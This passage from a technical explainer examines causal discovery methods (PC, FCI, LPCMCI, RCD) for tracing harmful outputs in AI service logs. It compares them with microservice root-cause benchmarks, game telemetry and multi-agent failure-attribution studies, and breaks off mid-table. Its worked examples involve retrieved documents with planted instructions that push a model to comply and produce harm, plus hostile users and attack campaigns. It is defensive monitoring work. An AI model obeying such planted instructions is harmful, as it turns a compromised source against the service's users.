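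| Server load | At busy times the retriever returns fewer documents and safety checks time out | number of documents → harm |
| Training data | A new model version writes longer answers and refuses less | answer length → harm |

An operator can fix some of these omissions by logging the server load and the exact model and prompt version with every request, or the current task with every step an agent takes. Training data stays the same within a model version, so it creates false links only in logs that span several versions. Holding the version fixed removes these links. Intent and attack campaigns are harder to record because only their effects reach the service.

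### What FCI adds to PC

FCI starts with the same search as PC, but when there are hidden causes, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one. FCI therefore marks provisional colliders, uses them to list more distant variables that might separate each linked pair, and tests the pair again with those variables held fixed. It then discards the provisional directions and orients the remaining links with a longer set of rules than PC's. Averin and colleagues warn that in the worst case the number of tests grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

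The output is a *partial ancestral graph*, in which each end of a link has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. An arrowhead at B means that B doesn't cause A, a tail at A means that A does cause B, and a circle means that the independences don't settle the matter. If the log is a fair sample of the traffic, the main combinations are:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables. They may also have a hidden common cause. |
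| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause. |
| A o→ B | B doesn't cause A. Either A causes B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | Either could cause the other, or they could have a hidden common cause. |

The original rules found every arrowhead that the independences determine, but not every tail. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) adds rules that find the remaining tails.

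### Ruling out a hidden common cause

The invented log with prompt length (L) included is a case where FCI can rule out a hidden common cause. As before, contaminated documents (R) and long prompts are unrelated, and each is independent of harm (H) given compliance (M). FCI finds the same links and arrowheads as PC, but it puts circles at R and L instead of tails:

R o→ M ←o L, and M → H

*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) explains that no graph with a hidden common cause of M and H implies the same independences as a Y structure. The arrow from M to H therefore means that M causes H and that the two share no hidden common cause.

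To see why, suppose user hostility is such a cause. One request in 20 comes from a hostile user, and the log doesn't record which. For hostile users, the model complies with 90% of requests that have a contaminated document and 70% of those that don't, and 40% of the compliant outputs to these users are harmful. Everything else stays the same.

M is now a collider between contamination and hostile intent, so among compliant requests, hostile users account for 6% of those with a contaminated document and 27% of those without. The harm rates in these two groups are 7.0% and 14.4%. R and H are therefore dependent given M, and FCI keeps the link between them. It keeps the link between L and H for the same reason.

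The only independence left is between R and L. FCI can't orient M o–o H from that, and time stamps only narrow it to M o→ H. Compliance might cause harm, hostile intent might cause both, or both explanations might hold, as they do here. PC would keep the same links but treat R → H as a direct effect, so an operator might conclude that contaminated documents make compliant requests safer.

FCI rules out a hidden common cause only if a test finds no dependence, but a test on a small log can miss a dependence that exists. The test needs about 3,500 requests to detect the effect of these hostile users 80% of the time. With 1,000 requests, it would miss the effect about 70% of the time, and FCI could then wrongly label the link from M to H as free of hidden common causes.

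Even in the favourable case, FCI leaves a circle at R. The operator learns that compliance causes harm, which was probably not in doubt, but not whether contaminated documents cause compliance. Entner (2013), in *Causal Structure Learning and Effect Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Models and Beyond*, describes a test that could settle this. It requires an earlier variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as a randomly timed rebuild of the search index. Suppose that:

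1. contamination and compliance are related,
2. rebuilds and compliance are related, and
3. rebuilds and compliance are independent once contamination is held fixed.

Under faithfulness, contamination then causes compliance, and the two have no hidden common cause. The operator could read the size of the effect directly from the log by comparing the compliance rates, 80% and 10%. Few logs are likely to contain a variable that allows this.

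### Hidden causes in time series

Time stamps don't remove the problem of hidden common causes, because a hidden cause can act on two signals with different delays. If a hidden campaign plants documents in the morning and sends manipulative prompts in the afternoon, contamination predicts flagged prompts without causing them. Transfer entropy from contamination to flagged prompts would be positive, and PCMCI would draw an arrow from one to the other.

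Entner's thesis also presents *tsFCI*, which applies FCI to sliding windows of a time series. With windows of four hourly bins, a log of 1,000 hours gives 997 overlapping windows. tsFCI uses time order to put an arrowhead at the later end of every lagged link. It also assumes stationarity, so when it orients a link, it orients every time-shifted copy the same way. When it deletes a link, it also deletes the copies whose shifted separating set still fits inside the window, which saves tests. Time order settles only the later end of a link, so the earlier end keeps its circle unless the independences show whether the earlier signal is a cause.

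The window also hides variables that occur before its first bin. Two signals that share a cause just before that bin will look related at the start of every window, even if the log records the cause. If a hidden signal carries over from one bin to the next, the dependences it creates can extend back over any number of bins.

Malinsky and Spirtes (2018), in *Causal Structure Learning from Multivariate Time Series in Settings with Unmeasured Confounding*, allow both arbitrary hidden processes and effects within the same time bin. Their method, *SVAR-FCI*, also deletes a link when the separating set for one of its time-shifted copies falls partly outside the window. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, point out that the correct graph still depends on the window's length, because lengthening the window can remove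 links that lie entirely within the shorter window, even if every test is right. Without hidden causes, the correct graph stops changing once the window covers the longest real delay.

### LPCMCI

Gerhardus and Runge found that SVAR-FCI misses many links when signals are strongly autocorrelated. PCMCI deals with autocorrelation by holding each signal's likely causes fixed. This is riskier when some causes are hidden. Holding the wrong variable fixed can create a dependence, and FCI doesn't identify causes until it has finished deleting links.

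The *LPCMCI* (Latent PCMCI) method alternates between deleting links and orienting them. Once it identifies a direct cause of a signal, it holds that cause fixed in later tests of the signal. It also skips conditioning sets that contain variables it has ruled out as causes of either signal being tested. After each preliminary pass, it restores all the links but keeps a record of the causes it found.

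In one simulated system, a hidden cause affected signals X and Y in the same time step, and Y affected Z one step later. With 500 time steps of data, SVAR-FCI usually missed the link between X and Y because each signal's dependence on its own past obscured the shared influence. LPCMCI held both pasts fixed and found the link. It could also mark the link as X ↔ Y. X's past was independent of Y given Y's own past, but became related to Y when X's present value was also held fixed, so X had to be a collider. The same was true with X and Y swapped.

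This reasoning works only if the hidden influence doesn't persist. An attack campaign that lasts for days would make yesterday's contamination correlate with today's flagged prompts, and conditioning on the recorded variables would not remove the correlation. LPCMCI would probably leave that link undecided.

In their main simulations, Gerhardus and Runge hid about 30% of the signals. With strong autocorrelation, LPCMCI recovered over 40 percentage points more of the correct marks on same-step links than SVAR-FCI, and 10 points more on lagged links. However, a slightly smaller share of the marks it placed on same-step links were correct. All the methods found fewer links as the number of signals grew.

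LPCMCI had no advantage with categorical data, such as logs full of yes/no columns. It did about as well as the older methods when run without preliminary passes, and worse when run with them.

The search for more distant separating variables is slow. If 100 variables might separate a pair, there are 166,751 sets of up to three to try for that pair alone. Gerhardus and Runge limited these sets to three variables (not counting the known causes that LPCMCI always holds fixed), but SVAR-FCI's running time still rose steeply with the maximum lag. LPCMCI with four preliminary passes took about as long as SVAR-FCI in most settings.

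A separate evaluation, *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (Reiser, 2022), was less encouraging. Reiser simulated 4,000 systems of 11 signals, hid three signals in each, and ran LPCMCI on 500 time steps. Its F1 score for finding links was 0.64, compared with 0.35 for random guessing. This score includes links between each signal and its own past, all of which LPCMCI found. For lagged links between different signals, the score was 0.38, compared with 0.29 for guessing, and 62% of the links LPCMCI reported were not in the correct graph. Reiser chose a lenient significance threshold of 0.26 to balance missed links against false ones.

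### Probes and labels that are sometimes wrong

Measurement error also creates a hidden variable. If the invented log records M only through the earlier probe, which is wrong 10% of the time, then actual compliance is a hidden common cause of the probe's reading and the harm.

| Probe reading | Harm rate with a contaminated document | Harm rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| compliant | 4.9% | 2.6% |
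| not compliant | 1.7% | 0.3% |

A "compliant" reading is correct 97% of the time after a contaminated document but only 50% of the time otherwise, because real compliance is much rarer without contamination. PC therefore keeps a false direct link from R to H.

FCI keeps the link too. With time stamps it draws R o→ H, which is correct because it allows for an indirect effect through an unrecorded variable, but it also allows for no effect. If the probe runs before the output is complete, FCI draws a similar link from the reading to harm, although changing the reading alone would not prevent any harm. Adding prompt length L doesn't help, because L also stays related to H when the reading is held fixed.

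An operator who knows the probe's error rate can do better. After a contaminated document, 3.604% of requests have a "compliant" reading and a harmful output, and 0.436% have a "not compliant" reading and a harmful output. Let a be the share of requests that are truly compliant and harmful, and b the share that are non-compliant and harmful. Then

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.03604

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.00436

which gives a = 0.04 and b = 0.0004. The same correction applied to the readings shows that the model complied in 80% of these requests, so the harm rates are 5% with compliance and 0.2% without. Requests with clean documents give the same two rates, and the false link disappears. The calculation assumes that the probe is equally accurate for clean and contaminated documents. Planted instructions that confused the probe would break that assumption.

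Errors in the harm labels are different, because these tests don't hold the label fixed. If a judge's errors depend only on whether the output is harmful, R is still independent of the label given M. If the contaminated text also influences the judge, R affects the label without going through M. A causal discovery method would be right to report that link, but the operator could mistake it for a direct effect on harm. Allowing for hidden causes, as FCI does, wouldn't prevent this mistake.

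### Selection

A log can also mislead because of which records it contains. Suppose an operator wants to know what makes the model write harmful text, but reviewers label only the outputs that users receive. The filter is on high alert after a contaminated document, when it blocks 90% of harmful outputs. Otherwise it blocks 20%. It never blocks a harmless output. These are the compliant requests in the invented log:

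| Contaminated document | Harmful outputs written | Outputs delivered and labelled | Harmful outputs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 7,640 | 40 (0.5%) |
| no | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 8,910 | 360 (4.0%) |

Contamination does not affect harm once the model has complied, but the two have a strong negative association in the labelled records. Across all requests, whether or not the model complied, it wrote harmful text in 4.0% of cases after a contaminated document and 0.7% otherwise, but the labelled harm rates are 0.4% and 0.5%.

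Keeping only flagged sessions has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of planted instructions and abusive accounts. The effect is harder to notice when it comes from users leaving. If most ordinary users give up after a refusal but determined attackers try again, the sessions that continue after a refusal will have an unusually high share of attackers. Refusals would then seem to cause harmful outputs later in the session.

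FCI can allow for selection, but its marks then support weaker conclusions. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes* explains that A → B then means, roughly, that A causes B or affects which records enter the data. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) notes that the pattern used above to rule out a hidden common cause of M and H does so only if there is no selection bias. Time order also becomes less useful, because a harmful output can affect whether its record receives a label. The fact that the output comes after retrieval therefore no longer justifies an arrowhead at the output's end of the link.

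LPCMCI assumes no selection, so running it on a log of flagged sessions could produce wrong results with high confidence. The operator can avoid much of this problem by keeping a random sample of all sessions and having people label a random sample of blocked outputs.

### Caution and usefulness

Gerhardus and Runge's test on real data shows what an analyst gains and loses by allowing for hidden causes. They used three years of daily flow measurements from one station each on the Iller, the Isar and the Danube in Bavaria. Water from the Iller reaches the Danube station within about a day. The Isar joins the Danube downstream of that station, so it can't affect the flow there. Rain affects the flow at all three stations but wasn't in the data.

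At the usual significance levels, SVAR-FCI linked the Iller to both of the other rivers but left a circle, meaning "undetermined", at both ends of each link. In most settings, LPCMCI correctly found that the Iller affects the Danube station. It attributed the link between the Iller and the Isar to a hidden common cause, but in some settings it wrongly reported that the Isar affects the Danube station. Heavy rain probably violated the assumption of stationarity, and a wave of attacks could violate it in an AI service's log.

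An operator who gets R o→ H faces a similar choice. If contaminated documents cause the harm, removing them would prevent most of the harmful outputs that follow them. If a campaign causes both, removing the documents might prevent none. PC would report a causal effect in either case, while FCI's result would allow either explanation. Reiser suggests using such uncertain graphs to reduce the number of experiments. If the results of a few experiments agree with the graph, the investigator may be able to skip some of the others.

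## Tests on ordinary software telemetry

Engineers have run PC-style methods on the logs of ordinary software for years, mostly for *root cause analysis*, which means finding out why a service failed. They usually study a *microservice* system, an application built from dozens or hundreds of small programs that call one another. Each program reports metrics such as processor load, memory use and response time, and a failure in one can disturb many others. Researchers can break a service on purpose and check whether a method identifies it, which is much harder with the causes of harmful AI outputs.

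### Planted faults

In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) compared nine causal discovery methods and 21 root-cause methods. They set up three demonstration applications: two small web shops, Sock Shop (15 services) and Online Boutique (12 services), and a booking site, Train Ticket (64 services). They caused 125 failures in each application, across five of its services, by overloading a processor, leaking memory, straining a disk, delaying network traffic or dropping packets while 100 to 200 simulated users were active.

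They tested the nine discovery methods on simulated data, where the true graph is known. The best F1 score was 0.54 when the score counted the direction of the links. On that measure, PC scored between 0.30 and 0.49 with ten signals and between 0.24 and 0.38 with 50. PC did better when the score ignored direction, but it still reached only about 0.46 with 50 signals.

PCMCI did much worse, with scores of 0.06 or less on the larger graphs. Fifty signals form 1,225 pairs, of which only about 100 had a true link, and PCMCI's graphs contained between about 990 and 1,220 errors. Nearly all of these must have been false links. Runge and colleagues' simulations had low error rates, but they counted each time lag separately. If an analyst links two signals whenever any of five lags in either direction passes a 5% test, about 40% of unrelated pairs will be linked by chance. Chance links can't be the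 whole explanation, because PCMCI's scores often fell further when it had more data.

Most of the PC- and FCI-based methods learn a graph, move through it from node to node, and select the service they reach most often as the root cause. *PageRank* and *random walk* are two ways of moving through the graph. Pham and colleagues scored each method by how often the broken service was among its top *k* suggestions, averaged over *k* from 1 to 5. The table shows each method's average score over the five fault types. Methods that needed the exact time of the failure were given it.

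| Method | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| PC with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| FCI with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| FCI with random walk | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| MicroCause (uses PCMCI) | 0.43 | 0.38 | too slow |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

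PC and FCI with PageRank were only slightly better than random choice. FCI with random walk looks better on the two web shops, but on Sock Shop it scored exactly 0.48 for every type of fault, which suggests that it gave much the same ranking whatever the fault. Pham and colleagues write that they were the first to include random choice in such a comparison, and that earlier published results for these methods look no better when compared with it.

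Poor graphs are probably one reason for these results, since a single wrong arrow can lead the search away from the cause. The ranking step also uses only the shape of the graph, and not how far each metric moved when the service failed.

### Methods that compare before and after

NSigma and BARO, the two best methods in the table, don't build a graph. NSigma measures how many standard deviations each metric moved after the failure and picks the one that moved most as the cause. BARO does the same with medians and interquartile ranges. Each takes about a hundredth of a second, while PC with PageRank takes about two minutes on Train Ticket.

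CIRCA uses a graph to predict each metric from its direct causes, then looks for metrics that the failure made hard to predict. It normally builds its graph from a record of which services call which, but Pham and colleagues had no such record and used PC's graph instead. CIRCA scored lower than NSigma on all three applications, so PC's graph doesn't seem to have helped.

The simple comparison works for faults like processor hogs because they directly raise the broken service's processor load, so the metric that moves most is usually close to the cause. In one set of simulated data, the faults instead changed how a signal depended on its causes, without necessarily producing a spike. With ten signals, NSigma scored 0.21 and BARO 0.22 on these faults, both below random choice (0.30), while RCD scored 0.89.

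NSigma also needs an accurate start time for the failure. When Pham and colleagues set that time 60 seconds too late, NSigma's score fell to 0.35 on Online Boutique and 0.05 on Train Ticket, while BARO's scores hardly changed. Suppose a processor's load is normally 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and jumps to 90%, a rise of 40 standard deviations. If a tenth of the supposedly normal records come from after the jump, their standard deviation rises to about 24 points, and the jump shrinks to about 3 standard deviations. With the same share of bad records, a 20-standard-deviation change in another metric also shrinks to about 3, so the two become hard to distinguish. BARO is less affected because it uses the median, which a few bad records barely change.

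### Treating the fault as an intervention

RCD (Root Cause Discovery) is the PC-style method in the table that was designed to compare two periods. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery*, Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues treat a fault as an intervention that changes how one variable responds to its causes. They add a context variable, F, which is 0 for records from before the failure and 1 for records made during it. A variable that responds to its causes as before is independent of F once its direct causes are held fixed. Variables that still depend on F are the suspected root causes.

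The invented log shows how this works. Suppose the share of requests with a contaminated document (R) rises from 10% to 30% one Monday. The model then complies (M) in 31% of requests instead of 17%, and harm (H) rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. All three columns have changed, but RCD can separate them:

- M is independent of F given R, because the model still complies with 80% of requests that have a contaminated document and 10% of the rest.
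- H is independent of F given M, because the harm rates are still 5% and 0.2%.
- R has no recorded cause that explains its change, so it stays linked to F.

RCD therefore blames R. If an update had instead made compliant answers more harmful, F would have stayed linked to H alone.

This design also reduces computation because RCD tests only for links to F and doesn't learn the rest of the graph. It splits the metrics into groups of five, finds the possible causes in each group, pools them and repeats. On simulated data with 500 metrics, it took about 22 seconds.

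RCD's first suggestion was right 98% of the time when it had 10,000 records from before the fault and 10,000 from after. Ikram and colleagues then planted processor and memory faults in five services of a running copy of Sock Shop and collected data for five minutes before and after each fault. In this test, RCD's first suggestion was right only 38% of the time on average, and a version that learned the whole graph was right 8% of the time. The smaller amount of data probably caused much of the drop. In a separate experiment by Pham and colleagues, RCD's score on Online Boutique rose from 0.13 with one minute of data to 0.79 with ten.

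RCD assumes a version of faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes. If an unrecorded attack campaign changed two columns on the same Monday, RCD would report both columns as causes instead of the campaign.

### Results since 2024

Newer benchmarks have more failures but mostly use the same applications. *RCAEval* (2024) contains 735 failure cases and 11 types of fault from three microservice systems. Pham (2026) again compares 21 methods in a doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, and writes that it is still unclear how well causal methods work in practice. One of the thesis's tools, TORAI, groups services by symptom severity and builds a causal graph only within each group. This keeps the graphs smaller, and causal discovery has been found to perform worst on large ones.

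*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested several methods on another 125 failures in Online Boutique, with about 2,100 records before each failure and 2,100 after. RCA-DCM, a new method based on deep causal models, ranked the true cause first in 78% of cases, compared with 70% for NSigma, 62% for BARO, 52% for CIRCA and 49% for RCD. With 125 failures, the best causal method's lead over NSigma, which doesn't use a graph, was still not statistically significant.

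Better use of a PC-style graph may change this. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu, in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, learn a partly directed graph before anything fails. After a failure, they calculate the probability that each suspect is the root cause, allowing for the arrows whose direction the graph leaves undecided. They report the best accuracy so far on three microservice systems, including when there are few records of the failure. An AI operator could also learn the graph in advance, since ordinary traffic is plentiful. But that traffic contains few harmful outputs, so the links into the harm column would still be the hardest to learn.

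### Network logs

In working systems, nobody knows all the causes, so researchers compare their results with engineers' records and judgement. In *Mining causality of network events in log data*, Kobayashi, Otomo and colleagues ran PC on 15 months of messages from a network that connects more than 800 academic organisations in Japan. The log held about 35 million messages from 158 routers and switches.

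Most of the researchers' work was preparing the logs for PC. They replaced the variable parts of each message, such as addresses and user names, with blanks, which left 1,789 message types. They then removed events that recur on a schedule, because these often coincide with one another. This removed 93% of the messages. For each remaining type on each device, they recorded whether it appeared in each minute, and they ran PC separately for each day and each part of the network.

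Simple association gave 1.78 million links, and PC with the G-test cut these to 16,196. Only 10% of these had a direction, and most described routine behaviour, such as a command and its acknowledgement. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore hid the most frequent 5% of link types, which left about five links a day for an engineer to read. Such a filter is risky for an AI operator, because if contaminated documents caused harm every day, it would hide that link as routine.

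An independence test based on partial correlation, which suits continuous data, left five times as many links as the G-test. In one incident, it produced 270 links among 70 events, while the G-test gave three links among the relevant events. Partial correlation works poorly on sparse event counts, and the column marking harmful outputs in an AI service's logs would be even sparser.

The engineers' trouble tickets gave a check on the results. Of the 188 tickets that had related messages in the log, PC found at least one relevant link for 139, or 74%. The rate was 86% for routing problems, which produce many messages, but only 31% for system problems such as hardware errors, which often appear in the log just once or a few times. These figures show that PC often pointed to the right events, but they don't show that it found the cause, or how many tickets the 1.78 million simple associations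 would have matched.

Kobayashi and colleagues drew their own explanation for three incidents and compared it with PC's graph. In one, a power cut had reset the connections between networks, and a monitoring script could no longer log in to a switch. PC correctly linked the resets to the failed logins. But across the three incidents, some arrows pointed the wrong way, and in one incident the root cause wasn't in the log. The researchers suggest using time stamps to correct the arrows, but carefully, because the clocks on different devices aren't always synchronized.

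### Server monitoring and outages

In *Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series*, Aït-Bachir, Assaad and colleagues used a stricter standard, a causal graph for each of four IT systems that experts had drawn or that followed from the system's design. They ran ten methods on seven datasets, each with 7 to 13 signals. The best F1 score on any dataset was 0.45, which they call far from satisfactory. If a method with that score misses as many links as it falsely reports, more than half of the links it reports are wrong.

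The scores were also unstable. PCMCI+ scored 0.40 on one recording of a messaging system and zero on another recording of the same system. The signals in the antivirus data arrived at different times, and changing how they were aligned raised the score of PCGCE, a PC-based method, from 0.30 to 0.45. Allowing longer delays between cause and effect then lowered it to 0.26. An operator without an expert's graph could not tell which of these settings to trust.

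The experts couldn't say whether faithfulness held in any of the four systems. Stationarity failed in all four, because servers move between normal, busy and critical states. Aït-Bachir and colleagues considered methods that allow for hidden common causes, such as FCI, but expected the resulting graphs to be less informative and harder for IT experts to interpret.

Two studies looked at real outages. Ikram and colleagues ran RCD on three outages in a production system with 25 services and counted it as successful if a metric from the right service was among its top seven. By that standard it succeeded each time. In one outage, where a message queue had got stuck, RCD ranked the queue's metrics second and third, behind the hit rate of a cache that wasn't among the faulty services. Ikram and colleagues suspect that an unrecorded variable affected both the queue and the cache. In another outage,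 the cause was a faulty update to an outside component that nobody was monitoring. RCD named the service that depended on it, so the engineers could tell where to look but not what to fix. An AI company that uses another company's model through an interface could easily be in the same position.

The other study, *ESRO* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), used PC as one part of a larger tool. It built a PC graph from about 44,000 alerts at a large software company and joined it to 182 written outage reports. During a new outage, the tool follows the graph from the current alerts to similar past outages and suggests the causes of those outages. Its suggestions matched the wording of the true root cause 16% better than those of earlier tools. Those tools used only the written reports, so the comparison doesn't show whether PC's graph was better than a list of alerts that tend to occur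 together.

### A live game

Most of these tests are meant to find which part of a system broke. An AI operator often wants to know something else, such as how much harm would fall if the service stopped showing certain documents. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026) studied a question of this kind in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*. They asked whether playing against other people on the first day makes players of an online role-playing game more likely to return the next day.

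The records covered 1,280 paying players. Of the 263 who tried the competitive mode, 89% came back the next day, compared with 65% of the rest. But players chose whether to try the mode, and those who chose it were already keener. They had fought about twice as many battles against the computer as the others, and 73% had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 42% of the others.

Dang and colleagues ran PC and two methods that score whole graphs, each at seven settings. They then used each graph to decide which variables to adjust for. The results depended on which arrows they ruled out beforehand:

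- When the only rule was that returning the next day can't cause anything earlier, 10 of the 21 runs gave an answer. Their graphs had no arrows into competitive play, so they adjusted for nothing and returned the raw 24-point gap.
- When a second rule said that no other variable causes a wallet connection, no run gave an answer.
- With the full set of rules, all 21 runs gave an effect of 17 points, or 14 after removing 110 players who had no close counterpart in the other group.

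The agreement of all 21 runs isn't independent confirmation. Their graphs differed, but in every one the wallet was the only variable to adjust for, so the runs all made the same adjustment to the same data and got the same number.

The graphs were also wrong in a way that mattered. They showed competitive play as a cause of the number of battles and sessions, although both counts came from before the player first entered the competitive mode. Because of these arrows, the analysis treated battles and sessions as effects and left them out. Dang and colleagues also calculated the effect with other adjustments:

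| Adjusted for | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4 | not given |
| Wallet | 13.9 | 8.1 to 19.8 |
| Wallet and battles | 7.5 | −0.9 to 15.8 |
| Wallet, battles and sessions | 4.3 | −4.7 to 13.3 |
| Wallet, battles, sessions and time on the first level | 5.6 | −3.3 to 14.4 |

(These figures leave out the same 110 players, which is why the raw gap is 19 points instead of 24.)

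Once the analysis includes the number of battles, every interval contains zero. The lower estimates seem more believable because all four variables came before the competitive play. When Dang and colleagues forbade the impossible arrows, the algorithms' graphs showed that wallet, battles and sessions all lead to competitive play. Their procedure then rejected these graphs because of an undirected link elsewhere, so it would have given the operator no estimate.

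Methods that allow for hidden causes helped even less. In a separate analysis, Dang and colleagues ran six methods related to FCI at seven settings each. Only 5 of the 42 runs produced an estimate, and those estimates ranged from 0 to 39 points.

The rules didn't transfer to a second game either. Dang and colleagues repeated the analysis on records of more than 9,000 World of Warcraft characters. When they looked for competitive play within 24 hours, no run produced an estimate under any set of rules. With a two-week window and the full rules, two-thirds of the runs produced an estimate, but half of those estimates were impossible, such as an effect of more than 100 points. A rule about how the game counted battles and sessions had been essential in the first game, but dropping its equivalent in World of Warcraft increased the number of usable estimates.

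### Checks that a hidden cause can pass

Analysts often test an estimate like this for robustness, and Dang and colleagues used three common checks. In the *placebo* check, they shuffled the column for competitive play among the players and confirmed that the effect disappeared. They also repeated the estimate on random parts of the data. Finally, they calculated an *E-value*, which says how strongly a hidden cause would have to be related to both competitive play and returning to explain the result away. If RR is the return rate with competitive play divided by the rate without it, after adjustment, then

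E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR was 1.19, so E was about 1.66. A hidden cause that made both competitive play and returning 1.66 times as likely could account for the whole effect. This is plausible, because three of the four recorded variables had ratios between 2.9 and 8.7 with competitive play and about 1.5 with returning. By the formula behind the E-value, a hidden cause with ratios of 2.9 and 1.5 could produce an RR of up to 2.9 × 1.5 / (2.9 + 1.5 − 1) ≈ 1.28 even if competitive play had no effect on returning.

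To test how useful the checks are, Dang and colleagues simulated players for whom they knew the true effect. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 points off.

When the data included every common cause, the procedure worked fairly well, and about 85% of runs gave estimates within 5 points of the true effect. When a hidden cause affected both competitive play and returning, 96.7% of runs passed every check, but all of those runs gave wrong estimates. Their average error was 13.9 points, which is larger than the true effect of 10.2 points.

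Increasing the number of simulated players from 500 to 5,000 didn't reduce the average error, which stayed near 14 points, but the share of runs that passed every check rose from 76% to 98%.

These checks can pass even when a hidden cause biases the estimate. The placebo test shuffles who played, which removes the link to the hidden cause along with any real effect, so the result is close to zero either way. The hidden cause biases every random subset of the data in the same way, so the subset estimates agree. A hidden cause that inflates the effect also inflates RR, which raises the E-value and makes the result look more robust. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

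FCI gave little warning of hidden causes. It marked a possible one near the variables of interest in 53% of runs with a hidden cause and 48% of runs without one.

A common cause that is recorded in the log can lead to the same errors if the tests miss it. In another version of the simulation, the log included the common cause, but its relation to competitive play was curved, with almost no linear correlation. Only about 1% of runs gave an estimate within 5 points of the true value, and nearly all the runs that passed every check were wrong. A test based on CMI might have found this relation, so this failure is easier to fix than the one with a hidden cause.

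### Differences between a web shop and an AI service

Some of this experience should apply to AI deployment logs. An AI operator investigating a sudden rise in harm can compare the periods before and after it, as RCD does, without learning the whole causal graph. Any method is also worth checking against random choice and a simple list of the variables that changed most.

That list is less likely to contain the cause in an AI service. A planted processor fault produces a spike in a metric that somebody already collects, but a poisoned web page or a badly worded system prompt may leave every such metric unchanged and affect only how the model responds to certain requests. Such causes resemble the simulated faults on which NSigma and BARO did worse than chance. RCD did well on those faults, but its data included the relevant variables.

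Engineers also know much more about the structure of a web shop than about the inside of an AI model. They can record which service calls which and use that to rule out impossible arrows in the causal graph. An AI operator can do the same for the order of retrieval, generation and filtering, but has no such record of what happens inside the model. Experts drew graphs of the IT systems to check the results against, but they could not draw a reliable graph of the model's internals.

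Faults in ordinary software are also usually easier to date. A crashed service produces errors every second, whereas harmful outputs may be so rare that a change in their rate takes days to notice. Suppose a service handles 10,000 turns a day and the model misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000, the rate that Williams and colleagues found for the calculator misbehaviour. The service would then see three or four cases a day. If the rate doubled, a typical day would have seven, but about one day in 15 has seven or more even at the original rate. An operator could easily misjudge when the problem began by a day or more, and NSigma failed when that time was off by a minute.

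The game is the closest match to an AI service because players, like the service's users, choose what to do for reasons the log doesn't record. It was otherwise an easier case, because about 70% of players returned and the log recorded this without error, whereas harmful outputs are rare and are often labeled by another model. Better labels would make an AI service's log more like the game's, but they wouldn't remove the bias caused by users' unrecorded intentions.

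## Studies of language-model agent logs

A language-model *agent* works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser and using the results to decide what to do next. Many systems split the work among several agents, so that one plans, another searches and a third writes the answer. Agent logs resemble those of a deployed AI service more than a web shop's metrics do. Since 2025, researchers have published dozens of methods that use these logs to find where a failed run went wrong, and at least one uses conditional independence tests.

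### Naming the step that went wrong

Most of this work uses the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The benchmark contains the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators named the *decisive error*, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made it.

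*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these runs, in which the agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right data. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six.

An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the benchmark's runs, and people designed the systems behind the other 58. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs average 8.7 steps in the algorithm-generated systems and 51.6 in the hand-crafted ones. Picking a step at random is right 19% of the time in the algorithm-generated runs and 4% of the time in the hand-crafted ones.

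When Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps, among the highest scores so far.

All of this is single-case attribution, so CI tests, which provide evidence about populations, are an odd tool for the job.

### The closest study

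Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried them anyway in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. One part of their system looks for the responsible agent. Another looks for the decisive step, using a procedure called CDC-MAS that resembles PC:

1. It describes each step by its technical difficulty, the interaction between agents, the timing and the consistency of the text. A transformer also compresses information about the task, the agents' settings and the course of the run into a list of numbers, the *context vector*.
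2. It runs CI tests, always holding the context vector fixed, to decide which links to keep.
3. It uses the context vector again to orient the links.
4. It ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. To get this effect, it multiplies the strengths of the links along each path from a step to the outcome, adjusts for context and adds up the paths. For example, if step 3 affects the outcome only through step 5, and the two links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, the effect before adjustment is 0.2.

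The system then simulates how the run would have ended if each suspected step had gone well, and combines the result with the estimated effect and a measure of confidence.

Ma and colleagues compared their system with three ways of asking GPT-4o to find the error. All-at-Once gives the model the whole log, Step-by-Step has it go through the log in order, and Binary Search has it repeatedly judge which half contains the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the algorithm-generated runs and then for the hand-crafted runs.

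| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
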